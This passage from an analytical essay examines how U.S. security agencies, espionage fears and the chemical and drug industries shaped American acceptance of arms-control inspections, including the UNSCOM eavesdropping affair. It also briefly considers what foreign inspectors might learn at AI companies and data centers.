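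Richard Perle, the Pentagon's senior arms control official until June 1987, telephoned the White House that November to say that he might not be able to support the treaty because American negotiators were giving way on verification. The aide who took the call suspected that Perle mainly wanted to save the nomination of his chosen successor, Frank Gaffney, who later campaigned against the chemical convention. Gaffney resigned the next day, and he and Perle then wrote an article-by-article critique of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say*. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to ‘Tilt’ to Stiff Verification* reported that by then the Soviets wanted more intrusive inspections than the Americans did on some of the unsettled points.

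The defense establishment was divided. Perle and Gaffney wanted stronger checks on the Soviet Union, and the CIA and FBI wanted fewer Soviet visitors near secret equipment. Weinberger wanted both, which was hard to arrange in a reciprocal treaty. The bureaucratic explanation fits offices that had something to hide at a particular site much better than it fits officials whose main job was to judge the treaty as a whole.

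An official speech in the same file as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* acknowledged that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would have given Washington more assurance, and the administration had given those up.

### The chemical weapons talks, 1984 to 1991

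George H. W. Bush, then vice president, made a similar demand to the international disarmament conference in 1984. He called for a ban on chemical weapons with inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

The American draft treaty was narrower than this slogan. It provided for unimpeded access to places that the host government controlled, according to the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*. That covered practically every Soviet factory but would have left out most of the American chemical industry. The negotiators' common draft later extended challenge inspections to all facilities, military and civilian, declared or undeclared. Under that draft, inspectors could visit American aircraft plants and intelligence stations that had no connection to chemicals, as well as Soviet ones.

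By August 1991 Bush was president, and his negotiators were asking for looser rules. Britain, Australia and Japan co-sponsored the American proposal despite some earlier doubts. France and Canada led the opposition, with support from most developed countries. China and most developing countries wanted even weaker inspections. Elisa Harris, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, complained that Bush, who had made the 1984 speech, was now arguing against intrusive inspections.

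Conservatives complained too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* said that the United States made a concession when it dropped its "any time, anywhere" demand, and that this sped up the negotiations. Heritage thought the convention was a bad deal, so it had a reason to emphasize the concession, but its claim about speed is plausible. A government that wants a treaty soon may give up the provision that most of its partners, and some of its own agencies, find hardest to accept.

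The best evidence of who wanted the change in 1991 is circumstantial, whereas in 1987 officials told reporters which agencies had objected. In 1990 the Defense Department started a program to prepare defense facilities for inspectors. The CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy, which had all objected in 1987, had joined it by 1996, according to the *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996). Officials who had begun studying what an inspector could learn at a particular site would have had good reasons to ask for limits, though this does not prove that they did.

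The split among American allies also suggests that secrets alone didn't determine a country's position. France had nuclear weapons, a large arms industry and many secret sites, yet it wanted stricter inspections than the United States did. Britain also had secrets to protect, but it didn't side with France. Something else must have affected how much weight each government gave to its security agencies, or how confident those agencies were that they could protect a site during a visit.

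The final convention kept challenge inspections but tempered them with managed access.

### Getting ready for inspectors

On January 15, 1988, five weeks after signing the INF Treaty, Reagan put the Pentagon in charge of inspections by ordering the defense secretary to create the On-Site Inspection Agency. It would send American inspectors to the Soviet Union and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites. Harahan reports early estimates of up to 400 staff and a budget of more than $120 million a year. The estimated budget covered both tasks, so it overstates the cost of letting Soviet inspectors in.

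The departments with secrets to protect had a permanent role in running the agency. Its director reported to the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, who was responsible for buying weapons. The State Department and the arms control agency chose two of the three deputies, and the director of the FBI chose the third, who handled counterintelligence. Under the treaty, American escorts had to stay with a Soviet team throughout its inspection.

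Before the treaty took effect, the agency held mock inspections in the United States and Europe to develop its procedures, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*. It also recruited many Russian linguists, who could translate for American teams in the Soviet Union and escort Soviet teams in the United States. People who had searched a Soviet base for hidden missile stages presumably had a good idea of what Soviet inspectors would look for in Utah.

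The readiness program of 1990 extended this work to sites that might receive inspectors under other treaties. Its staff ran workshops, trained employees and assessed each site's security, according to the *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). The Department of Commerce also belonged to the program, which suggests the government expected private companies to need help. The most sensitive sites house special access programs, secret projects that even most people with security clearances know nothing about. The Department of Defense's internal instruction *DoDI 5205.10* (2009) gave the office that oversees those projects a role in designing the training on how to protect secrets during arms control visits.

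In 2010, while New START awaited a Senate vote, Pentagon inspectors rehearsed a Russian visit at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They examined three B-52 bombers, their weapons and several empty hangars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The inspectors came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which had taken over the readiness program by 1999. The agency also escorts OPCW inspectors at declared American military sites, according to DTRA's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*.

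This preparation probably made the security agencies less hostile to inspection over time. Officials who have rehearsed a visit and know which equipment to cover have less reason to block the next treaty than officials who can only imagine what might go wrong. Anderson and McDonald explained New START's warhead inspections in much the same way. But the rehearsals covered routine visits to listed military sites, so they provide little evidence about whether a base could protect itself if inspectors arrived to search a building that nobody had prepared.

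### The biodefense disclosures of 2001

In the summer of 2001, the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol on biological weapons inspections. A few weeks later, on September 4, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported in The New York Times that the United States had been running secret research on biological weapons. The projects copied the main steps a state or a terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat, but some thought the work tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention.

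In one project, intelligence officials who feared that a germ bomb was for sale on the international market tried to buy one, failed, and built a model without a fuse or other parts it needed to work, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The Defense Intelligence Agency was studying whether to develop a modified strain of anthrax, according to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). There was also a germ laboratory in Nevada.

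RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive. The convention allows defensive work, including work with small quantities of dangerous germs, so the legal question depended largely on the work's purpose. Inspectors who found a model germ bomb in an undeclared American laboratory would have had to rely on the government's explanation of why it was there, and the United States would hardly have accepted such an explanation from Iraq.

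The Times of London reported that critics saw the secret research as one reason Bush rejected the protocol, because it would have required the United States to reveal whether and where it was doing defensive germ research. A reporter asked the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, whether the administration had refused the protocol to keep the programs confidential. She answered "Absolutely not," and then said that the protocol's foremost problem was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense".

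Her second answer weakens the first. Even if nobody in the administration was trying to hide these particular projects, officials evidently did not want inspectors interfering with biodefense in general, which is the sort of objection the bureaucratic explanation predicts.

This inference has limits. The research began under Bill Clinton, whose negotiators kept working on the protocol, so the existence of secret projects did not by itself make the United States walk away. Also, not all of the work was hidden from outsiders. According to a question at the Pentagon briefing, preserved in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001), the government had given reporters from The New York Times and ABC News a tour of the Nevada laboratory. But officials decide what reporters see on a press tour, and an inspector with a legal right of access might have asked to see other parts of the laboratory.

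### Exemptions more than refusals

An agency can protect a secret without defeating a whole treaty, by keeping a site off the inspection list, covering the equipment or securing a right to refuse a visit. If the bureaucratic explanation is right, the United States will therefore usually accept inspection with exemptions. This will be true under presidents of either party, because an election does not change the secrets that the Pentagon and the CIA have to protect.

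Much of the record fits the defense establishment explanation. Reagan agreed to inspections at listed missile sites, and George H. W. Bush asked for limits on chemical inspections. Clinton signed the law that let a president refuse such inspections, and Obama's New START allowed the United States to shroud its warheads. These presidents had no shared theory of sovereignty, and their parties disagreed about arms control, but they all protected military secrets in similar ways. The sovereigntist and Senate explanations account for this continuity less well.

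The test ban fits this pattern less well. The directors of the weapons laboratories gave the treaty conditional support, even though they had more at stake than almost anyone and inspectors might have asked to visit land around the Nevada Test Site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, Senate opponents were more hostile to the treaty than the institutions whose secrets inspectors might have seen.

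The explanation also does little to show why presidents sometimes overrule the agencies. Reagan accepted Soviet monitors at an American missile plant, though intelligence officials were divided, because the United States could not otherwise monitor the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The agencies' objections helped limit how much the inspectors could see, but the decision to admit them at all seems to have depended on what Americans would learn in return.

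The biological weapons protocol, which the administration rejected in 2001, is the hardest case to explain by secrecy alone. The administration could have pressed for an exemption for biodefense laboratories, or for the right to cover equipment during a visit, as American negotiators had done in missile and chemical weapons talks. Officials who only wanted to protect a few secret projects would probably have tried that before rejecting the whole protocol.

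## Fear of espionage by inspectors, and the UNSCOM revelations

The security agencies that wanted exemptions for secret sites also worried that some inspectors would be spies. A shroud over equipment protects it from an honest inspector, but less well from one whose government has told him what to look for. The worry is reasonable, and the best evidence for it is what American intelligence did inside a United Nations inspection agency in Iraq in the 1990s.

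### What an inspector can learn

An expert inspector with a hidden purpose can learn how a plant works from its layout and the labels on its machines. A chemical sample taken to look for nerve agent may also reveal what goes into a company's new pesticide. In interviews he can learn which employees know the most and which are unhappy, and his government might later try to recruit them. He can also leave something behind, such as a microphone inside equipment that the treaty lets him install.

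Inspection treaties have fairly standard defenses against spying by inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends its members the names of its inspectors, and a member can refuse any of them, but not once an inspection is on its way. The host's escorts stay with the team. Inspectors may bring only approved types of equipment, which the host can examine on arrival, and they must keep what they learn confidential. These rules work best against careless inspectors, because a host can refuse a spy only if it knows who he is, and escorts can't stop him from remembering what he saw.

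At Magna, the United States knew which government would read the inspectors' reports, so it could treat every Soviet monitor as a possible intelligence officer. An international inspector is harder to assess because he may be loyal to the agency, may report to his own government, or may be selling information to a third government.

### UNSCOM's dependence on governments

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, came out of the cease-fire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. Iraq could not export oil freely until it did. The IAEA took the lead on nuclear weapons and UNSCOM handled the rest.

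UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, expected a quick technical job because the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. According to Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he changed his mind within a month or two, after Iraqis fired at inspectors who were chasing a convoy of trucks leaving a suspected nuclear site.

Because Iraq had lost the war, it had few of the usual defenses against inspectors. Ekeus said that before the war, Iraq had approved the IAEA's inspectors in advance. UNSCOM chose its own inspectors and also sent them to undeclared sites.

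UNSCOM had to find the weapons and began without even maps, according to the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Charles Duelfer* (2000), an interview with the American who became its deputy chairman in 1993 on loan from the State Department. The United States provided a U-2 reconnaissance plane with crews, which cost about $7 million a year, at no charge to the UN. With Britain, Canada and Australia, it also ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where inspectors could get maps and secure briefings before flying to Baghdad. Many inspectors were government employees on loan. Duelfer thought this was unavoidable, since experts on ballistic missiles mostly work for national security agencies rather than organizations like the Red Cross.

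Scott Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer who had inspected Soviet sites under the INF Treaty, joined UNSCOM in 1991 to set up a unit that analyzed incoming information. He later went back to the Marines for a time, and when he returned to the commission in 1995, the Pentagon paid his salary because UN staffing rules kept the commission from rehiring him. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), recorded shortly before the scandal broke, he said that the important jobs on inspection teams had gradually gone to Americans and Britons because their governments offered the best experts. He also said that Ekeus and Washington had approved an arrangement for Israeli analysts to study the U-2 film.

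Everyone who served with UNSCOM signed a contract not to take instructions from governments or pass them information without permission. Ekeus believed most kept to it. When asked how much information went back to governments through their nationals on the staff, Duelfer answered, "Frankly, a lot."

Iraq had its own sources inside the commission. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had directed much of the Iraqi weapons program, defected to Jordan. When Ekeus came to meet him, Kamel demanded that UNSCOM's Syrian translator leave the room, saying that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator on the commission's staff. Duelfer was never sure that the man in the room was the one Kamel meant, but he later became certain that Iraq had paid another person on the UN payroll.

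### Two listening operations

After Kamel left, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, which convinced UNSCOM that Iraq was still hiding weapons material and had an organized system for moving it out of the inspectors' way. UNSCOM decided to study the system by provoking it, in an operation code-named Shake the Tree. A team would arrive at a sensitive site without warning while the U-2 photographed the area and inspectors listened to Iraqi guards on the radio. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors recorded the signals on commercial equipment in 1996 and 1997 and sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

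Ekeus approved of the eavesdropping, since the Iraqis were listening to every word his inspectors said. He insisted that several countries take part and said the United States was not the lead country. But Ritter told PBS in 1999 that the United States eventually took over the whole program and that UNSCOM no longer knew how much information it was gathering.

The other operation used UNSCOM's cameras. By the late 1990s the commission was monitoring more than 300 Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories, partly with video cameras. Inspectors at first had to drive out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman (1999), the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside them that could pick up microwave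 messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, mostly about ordinary military matters. One UNSCOM inspector remarked that the commission had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its soldiers.

UNSCOM had asked for technical help with the cameras, which gave the operatives their cover. The lead engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, an American colonel. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Some UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when the U-2 passed overhead. Gellman's sources said that an Iranian agent in Baghdad had also noticed coded transmissions, that Britain intercepted his report, and that the US National Security Agency did not explain the transmissions when the British asked about them.

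American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely and wanted their own access to Iraqi communications in case UNSCOM changed or closed.

### The disclosures and the American reply

On January 6, 1999, three weeks after American and British forces bombed Iraq, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Post said Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had convincing evidence of this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, another newspaper reported that Annan had told his staff he knew nothing about it.

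*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that Clinton administration officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work. The officials denied that the United States and UNSCOM had eavesdropped together as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. A senior official told reporters that the Americans on the teams had all worked for UNSCOM and had not reported separately to Washington, though the government debriefed them afterward. In late February a State Department spokesman still dismissed the espionage charges as fit only for Saddam's propaganda.

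Gellman's article about the hidden antennas appeared on March 2. This time the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House declined to repeat a categorical denial. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known about it.

The State Department's James Rubin would not confirm any spying either, but he argued that Iraq was a special case because other arms control arrangements were voluntary. He had a point, since a country that joins a treaty can insist on vetting inspectors and Iraq could not. But being able to examine equipment might not have protected Iraq from spying. The relay stations stood in the open, and Ekeus said Iraqi agents were always taking them apart, but if Gellman was right, the agents missed the antennas.

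### What is established and what is disputed

The American government confirmed that coded Iraqi security communications were intercepted, and UNSCOM's leaders knew of the interception. Duelfer's account also leaves little doubt that governments learned a lot from their nationals on the inspection teams.

The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and classified documents, but it is still fairly strong. The account is detailed, some of the sources explained why the agencies had done it, and the administration stopped denying it. Ekeus at first told Gellman it could not be true. In the PBS program, broadcast the following month, he called it a "fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it. A year later he said he did not know whether it had happened, but it would have been "stupid beyond belief". Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded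 him in 1997, told PBS it would have been wrong if it had happened, and close associates said he complained in private that he and Ekeus might have been "played for suckers".

Duelfer's role is disputed. Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer about the antennas so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Ritter says he once took suspicions about American activity to Duelfer, who advised him to stop digging or face trouble with the FBI. In an interview, Duelfer said that governments were not inserting people into the staff. He said UNSCOM asked for particular skills and each government decided where to find them. Even if that is accurate, a government could have answered a request for an engineer by sending a spy.

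It is also unclear how much of the listening served disarmament. The Iraqi units that hid weapons also protected Saddam, so recordings of their radio traffic could help inspectors find weapons but could also help others find him. Ekeus later became more critical. According to BBC News, he told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States had sought information on how the Iraqi security services worked and where Saddam was. Iraq's UN ambassador soon circulated the interview to the Security Council with a stronger summary. *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002) said that the Americans had placed spies in the commission disguised as experts.

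The most serious charge is that the United States used inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets in December 1998. Ritter said bombs hit the sleeping quarters of Saddam's bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit that only his team had known about. According to the NZ Herald, Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, said bombs hit some sites about a week after inspectors had checked them. Butler doubted that the Pentagon would rely on one source when it had so many others. Sellström's timing fits Ritter's charge, but the Pentagon might have chosen the same sites anyway.

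Ritter knew more about Shake the Tree than most people who have discussed it publicly, but he was also angry. He had resigned in August 1998 because he thought Washington was holding back inspections, and the FBI was investigating his contacts with Israel. In his interview that October, he described UNSCOM as firmly in charge of its relations with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with what he told PBS a few months later. By 2005 he had written a book whose subtitle described an "intelligence conspiracy" to undermine the UN, according to Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005).

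### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing in December 1998, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. Duelfer thought Baghdad had decided the previous August that cooperation was pointless because the United States would never agree to lift the embargo. But the disclosures made it much harder to send the same commission back. Ekeus said they gave Russia and others a way to attack it. David Kay, a former chief inspector, blamed Ritter for talking about intelligence operations when, in Kay's view, the real problem was Iraqi behavior. *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) reports that Butler left at the end of June 1999, by which time UNSCOM was effectively finished.

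In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Under Resolution 1284, the new commission's staff would be international civil servants subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. They were to come from as many countries as possible. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, so it no longer needed to borrow staff on government salaries. Annan, with strong American support, nominated Ekeus to run the commission, but the Council did not approve him, according to Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, and settled on Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return.

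These rules dealt with UNSCOM's most obvious weakness, though Duelfer doubted that UN employees were safer than borrowed experts. If a borrowed expert leaked information, UNSCOM could call his government and have him home in two days. Firing a UN employee was nearly impossible, because the evidence might come from a defector who couldn't be named in a personnel hearing. Duelfer was probably right that borrowed experts were easier to remove, but a government that had planted one would presumably send another.

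UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American invasion in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American teams led by Kay and then Duelfer searched after the invasion and found none either. UNMOVIC, which kept its distance from intelligence services, had come closer to the truth than those services had, although UNSCOM had already done much of the work of disarming Iraq.

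### The fear in American debates

American officials worried that inspectors would spy even before UNSCOM, as Weinberger's objections to the INF inspections showed. At the 1997 Senate hearings on the Chemical Weapons Convention, opponents warned that foreign inspectors could use plant visits for industrial espionage. The proposed ban on inspectors from countries that Washington distrusted was partly a response to this fear.

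If Gellman's account is right, American agencies were secretly using an international inspectorate in Iraq during the same months. Most senators probably did not know this, but the intelligence officials who advised on inspection treaties would have had a real example of how a hostile government might exploit inspections. That experience could have made them more cautious about foreign inspectors, though no public document shows that it did.

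Fear of espionage affected the terms of inspection more than whether the United States accepted it. The Senate approved the INF Treaty even though it could expect some of the Soviet monitors to be intelligence officers. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it struck out a proposed ban on inspectors from certain countries. Escorts, limits on samples and penalties for leaks were enough to secure the necessary two-thirds majority.

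It is hard to establish whether an international inspector has ever spied on American soil, because a government that caught one spying would often have good reasons to send him home quietly, such as protecting the source who exposed him. The public case for the fear therefore depends mainly on the UNSCOM accounts of what American agencies did to Iraq, which had lost a war and could not choose its inspectors. Those accounts show how useful an inspectorate can be to a spy, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a spy would get past American escorts.

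### What a spy could take from an AI company

Stolen model weights would save a spy's government the expense of training its own model. Training methods are also valuable, and they are easier to take because an expert can remember which data or technique made a model better. American export rules already cover some such disclosures. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the rules generally treat it as an export to that person's country, which may require a license. Letting the visitor see it can count as revealing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration also placed export controls on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, but that May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. An inspection agreement would probably need an exemption for inspectors who had to see controlled technology.

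How much an inspector could steal depends heavily on where he works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras to check that none leave. Such an inspector would learn the size and layout of the site, but he would not need to see any code or weights. The danger would be the equipment he left behind, as with the camera relays in Iraq, so the company would want to supply the cameras itself or take his apart before they were installed. An inspector posted with a research team would be much harder to guard against, since he would spend months hearing engineers explain what worked and learning which of them might accept a job or a bribe. Fear of espionage should therefore produce much stronger resistance to foreign inspectors in research offices than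 in data centers. But counting chips does not reveal what a company is doing with them, and Scher and Thiergart think some ways of finding out would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

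## Industry pressure: chemical makers for inspection, drug makers against

Companies have a stake in inspection treaties because they bear the loss if an inspector steals a formula. According to the industrial explanation, they work out whether a treaty would help or hurt them and tell Washington, which usually goes along. Chemical and drug makers provide a fairly good test of this explanation because both faced multilateral inspection in the 1990s. The chemical makers helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. The drug makers objected to much of the inspection system that diplomats were drafting for biological weapons, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

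### Why the chemical makers wanted the treaty

American diplomats brought the chemical industry in early. In 1978 they invited its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, to advise them on the ban they were negotiating, as the weapons analyst Jonathan Tucker (1998) recounts in *Strengthening the BWC*. The association advised them for several years and did much to shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality.

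The companies also tried out the inspection rules. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that his members had started with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics. They had helped develop the inspection procedures and then put them through "live-fire tests over and over again," according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. A manager who has hosted a trial inspection presumably knows better what inspectors will ask to see and what he can keep out of view.

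The convention also threatened companies in countries that stayed out, because it restricts members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it lists as most useful for weapons. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, said these restrictions were mainly meant to penalize countries that refused to join. If the Senate had rejected the convention, the penalty would have fallen on American exporters, which Clinton (1997) called ironic in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The association put the sales at risk at $600 million a year, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

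That was about one percent of the $60 billion in exports that Webber claimed for the industry in a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. The losses would have hurt some companies badly, but they seem too small to explain the whole industry's enthusiasm. The trade penalty also can't explain why the association was helping diplomats in 1978, when no treaty existed. More likely, years of drafting and testing had made inspections tolerable, and the penalty made joining the treaty urgent by 1997.

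The Heritage Foundation suggested a different commercial motive, which was that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran because the convention called for cooperation in the peaceful uses of chemistry. The association replied that the convention did not override American export controls.

Senators had apparently expected the chemical industry to oppose the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of the association's leaders said that senators acted surprised whenever he came to their offices to promote the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). Tucker thought the industry's endorsement was crucial to the Senate's approval in 1997.

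### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In January 1995 its members began negotiating a supplementary agreement, called a protocol, to help show whether countries were complying.

Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas or sarin weighs many tons and requires a large plant, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax can be enough, Tucker wrote, and the equipment that grows germs for weapons also makes vaccines, yogurt and beer. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company has to produce a large quantity of the toxin and then inactivate it, so an inspector who arrives before the inactivation has to judge what the company intends to do with the toxin.

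In the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text. It had four main elements, according to Harris (2001), in *Statement by Elisa D. Harris*, her testimony to a House committee:

- Countries would declare the facilities and activities that someone could most easily misuse to make biological weapons.
- They could question each other's declarations, and an unresolved question might lead to a visit.
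- Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations.
- A country could ask for a challenge investigation if it suspected another of developing, producing or using biological weapons.

### What the drug makers would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association, endorsed the protocol's goals in May 1996. PhRMA would accept declarations and challenge investigations, but not random visits. It also wanted three-quarters of the protocol's governing council to approve each challenge, on evidence amounting to probable cause, and the company to decide what counted as a trade secret.

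The drug makers gave up little by accepting challenge inspections that required probable cause. According to Tucker, they assumed that nobody would ever find such cause against a legitimate commercial plant. Random visits, by contrast, could be made to any declared site, even if its owner was honest.

PhRMA argued that drug companies had far more valuable secrets than makers of bulk chemicals. The DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion, by one estimate. The association also feared for its members' reputations, since a newspaper might report that weapons inspectors had visited a vaccine factory without explaining that they had picked it by lottery. When diplomats discussed "clarification visits" to resolve questions about a declaration, industry representatives called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection," Lisa Seachrist reported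 for BioWorld, a biotechnology news service.

In 1994, a Russian team toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement in which American, British and Russian officials visited each other's biological sites. This was the drug industry's one notable experience with foreign visitors. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of inspections.

The White House also did not consult PhRMA on the negotiating position it announced in 1998, and Tucker warned that the resulting distrust could eventually keep the Senate from approving the protocol. According to Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* (2001), other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks and concluded from all of them that inspectors could protect confidential information. The United States reported none. The drug makers therefore had neither the long partnership with negotiators nor the repeated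 practice inspections that had reassured the chemical makers.

The drug makers were still willing to bargain. In August 2000 PhRMA representatives and members of the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues. The two sides still disagreed about visits that did not follow an accusation, but they agreed on what an American implementing law should contain. Site managers, rather than the government, would decide what inspectors could see. Companies would review the declarations that covered their plants and could comment on proposed inspectors. The paper said these terms would encourage "further industry support for the protocol", which suggests that PhRMA did not oppose every form of protocol.

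### How Washington weakened the draft

For the first three years of the talks, the American delegation had little to propose because agencies in Washington could not agree. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted fewer inspections and stricter evidence requirements for challenges. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, wanted more intrusive inspections that were more likely to catch cheats. Clinton's cabinet settled on a compromise in January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons. That month Clinton called for an international inspection system in his State of the Union address, while a White House fact sheet ruled out random visits.

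Britain and most other Western countries wanted those visits, and Tóth kept a version of them. But the United States won many other concessions, according to Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons. She said American negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefense facilities, a ban on taking samples during visits, and more control for the host over where inspectors could go. She said they had also weakened the purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations".

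Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, so she had reason to blame Washington for its defects. Harris, who had worked on the issue in Clinton's White House, saw the protections as a reason to accept the text. She testified that the administration believed the protocol could produce useful evidence about other countries without endangering American commercial or military interests.

### Mahley's statement

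On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the text of the Biological Weapons Protocol, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), from the State Department's news service, Washington File, gives his reasons at length.

Mahley's main argument was that inspections would not work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they often changed. Chemical inspectors could visit a limited number of recognizable plants, but almost any sizable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Countries would therefore declare a somewhat arbitrary selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He said his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections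 physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

He then described the drawbacks. The United States had the largest biodefense program any participant had described, and declaring all of it would expose too much. Visitors to a company could infer its market size from its plant's capacity, or copy an efficient equipment layout. If the company hid those things, as the rules allowed, it might look guilty. He also objected to developing countries' demands to dismantle the Australia Group, through which about 30 industrial countries informally coordinated controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons.

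Mahley added that the text did not meet conditions the United States needed for Senate approval. But he had already said that no modification could make the inspections work, so the United States would have rejected the text even with a friendlier Senate.

More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The negotiations collapsed, Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

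### Rosenberg's case against the decision

Rosenberg had set out her objections shortly before the announcement, when the result of the administration's review was already public. She accused officials of expecting the protocol to catch every cheat, when it was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could then pursue. Citing a former senior CIA official, she argued that a government with a secret program would want to hide it in an ordinary commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a secret site, which would be riskier and harder to supply.

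Some American officials had recently agreed with much of this. In September 2000 the Pentagon's Susan Koch called the protocol "an important and useful contribution" to nonproliferation, according to the International Information Programs office. Rosenberg noted that Mahley himself told Congress that month that the protocol could complicate cheating and that its effect on American facilities "should be manageable".

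Opponents of inspection also had a serious argument. Edward Lacey of the State Department testified in July 2001 that the Biological Weapons Convention was "inherently difficult to verify," particularly for an international organization, and that detecting violations required national intelligence, according to the International Information Programs office. The Soviet Union had joined the convention while running a secret program that eventually employed more than 60,000 people, some at nominally civilian sites.

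Experience in Iraq supports both sides to some extent. UNSCOM's inspectors found that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria, which was strong circumstantial evidence of a weapons program. They found this partly by auditing records, without catching anyone making weapons, which is roughly how Rosenberg expected inspectors to be useful. But UNSCOM had far greater powers than the protocol would have given inspectors, and Iraq admitted producing biological weapons only after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995.

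The administration was therefore probably right that a determined government could get past the protocol's inspectors. Its claim that no changes could have made them useful is much harder to believe. Harris summarized its position as saying the protocol was too weak to catch cheats but strong enough to threaten American secrets. Both complaints can be true, because a visit can miss a hidden laboratory and still expose an honest company's secrets. But if Rosenberg is right about the negotiations, American demands for protection helped make the protocol weak.

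### Whether industry decided the outcome

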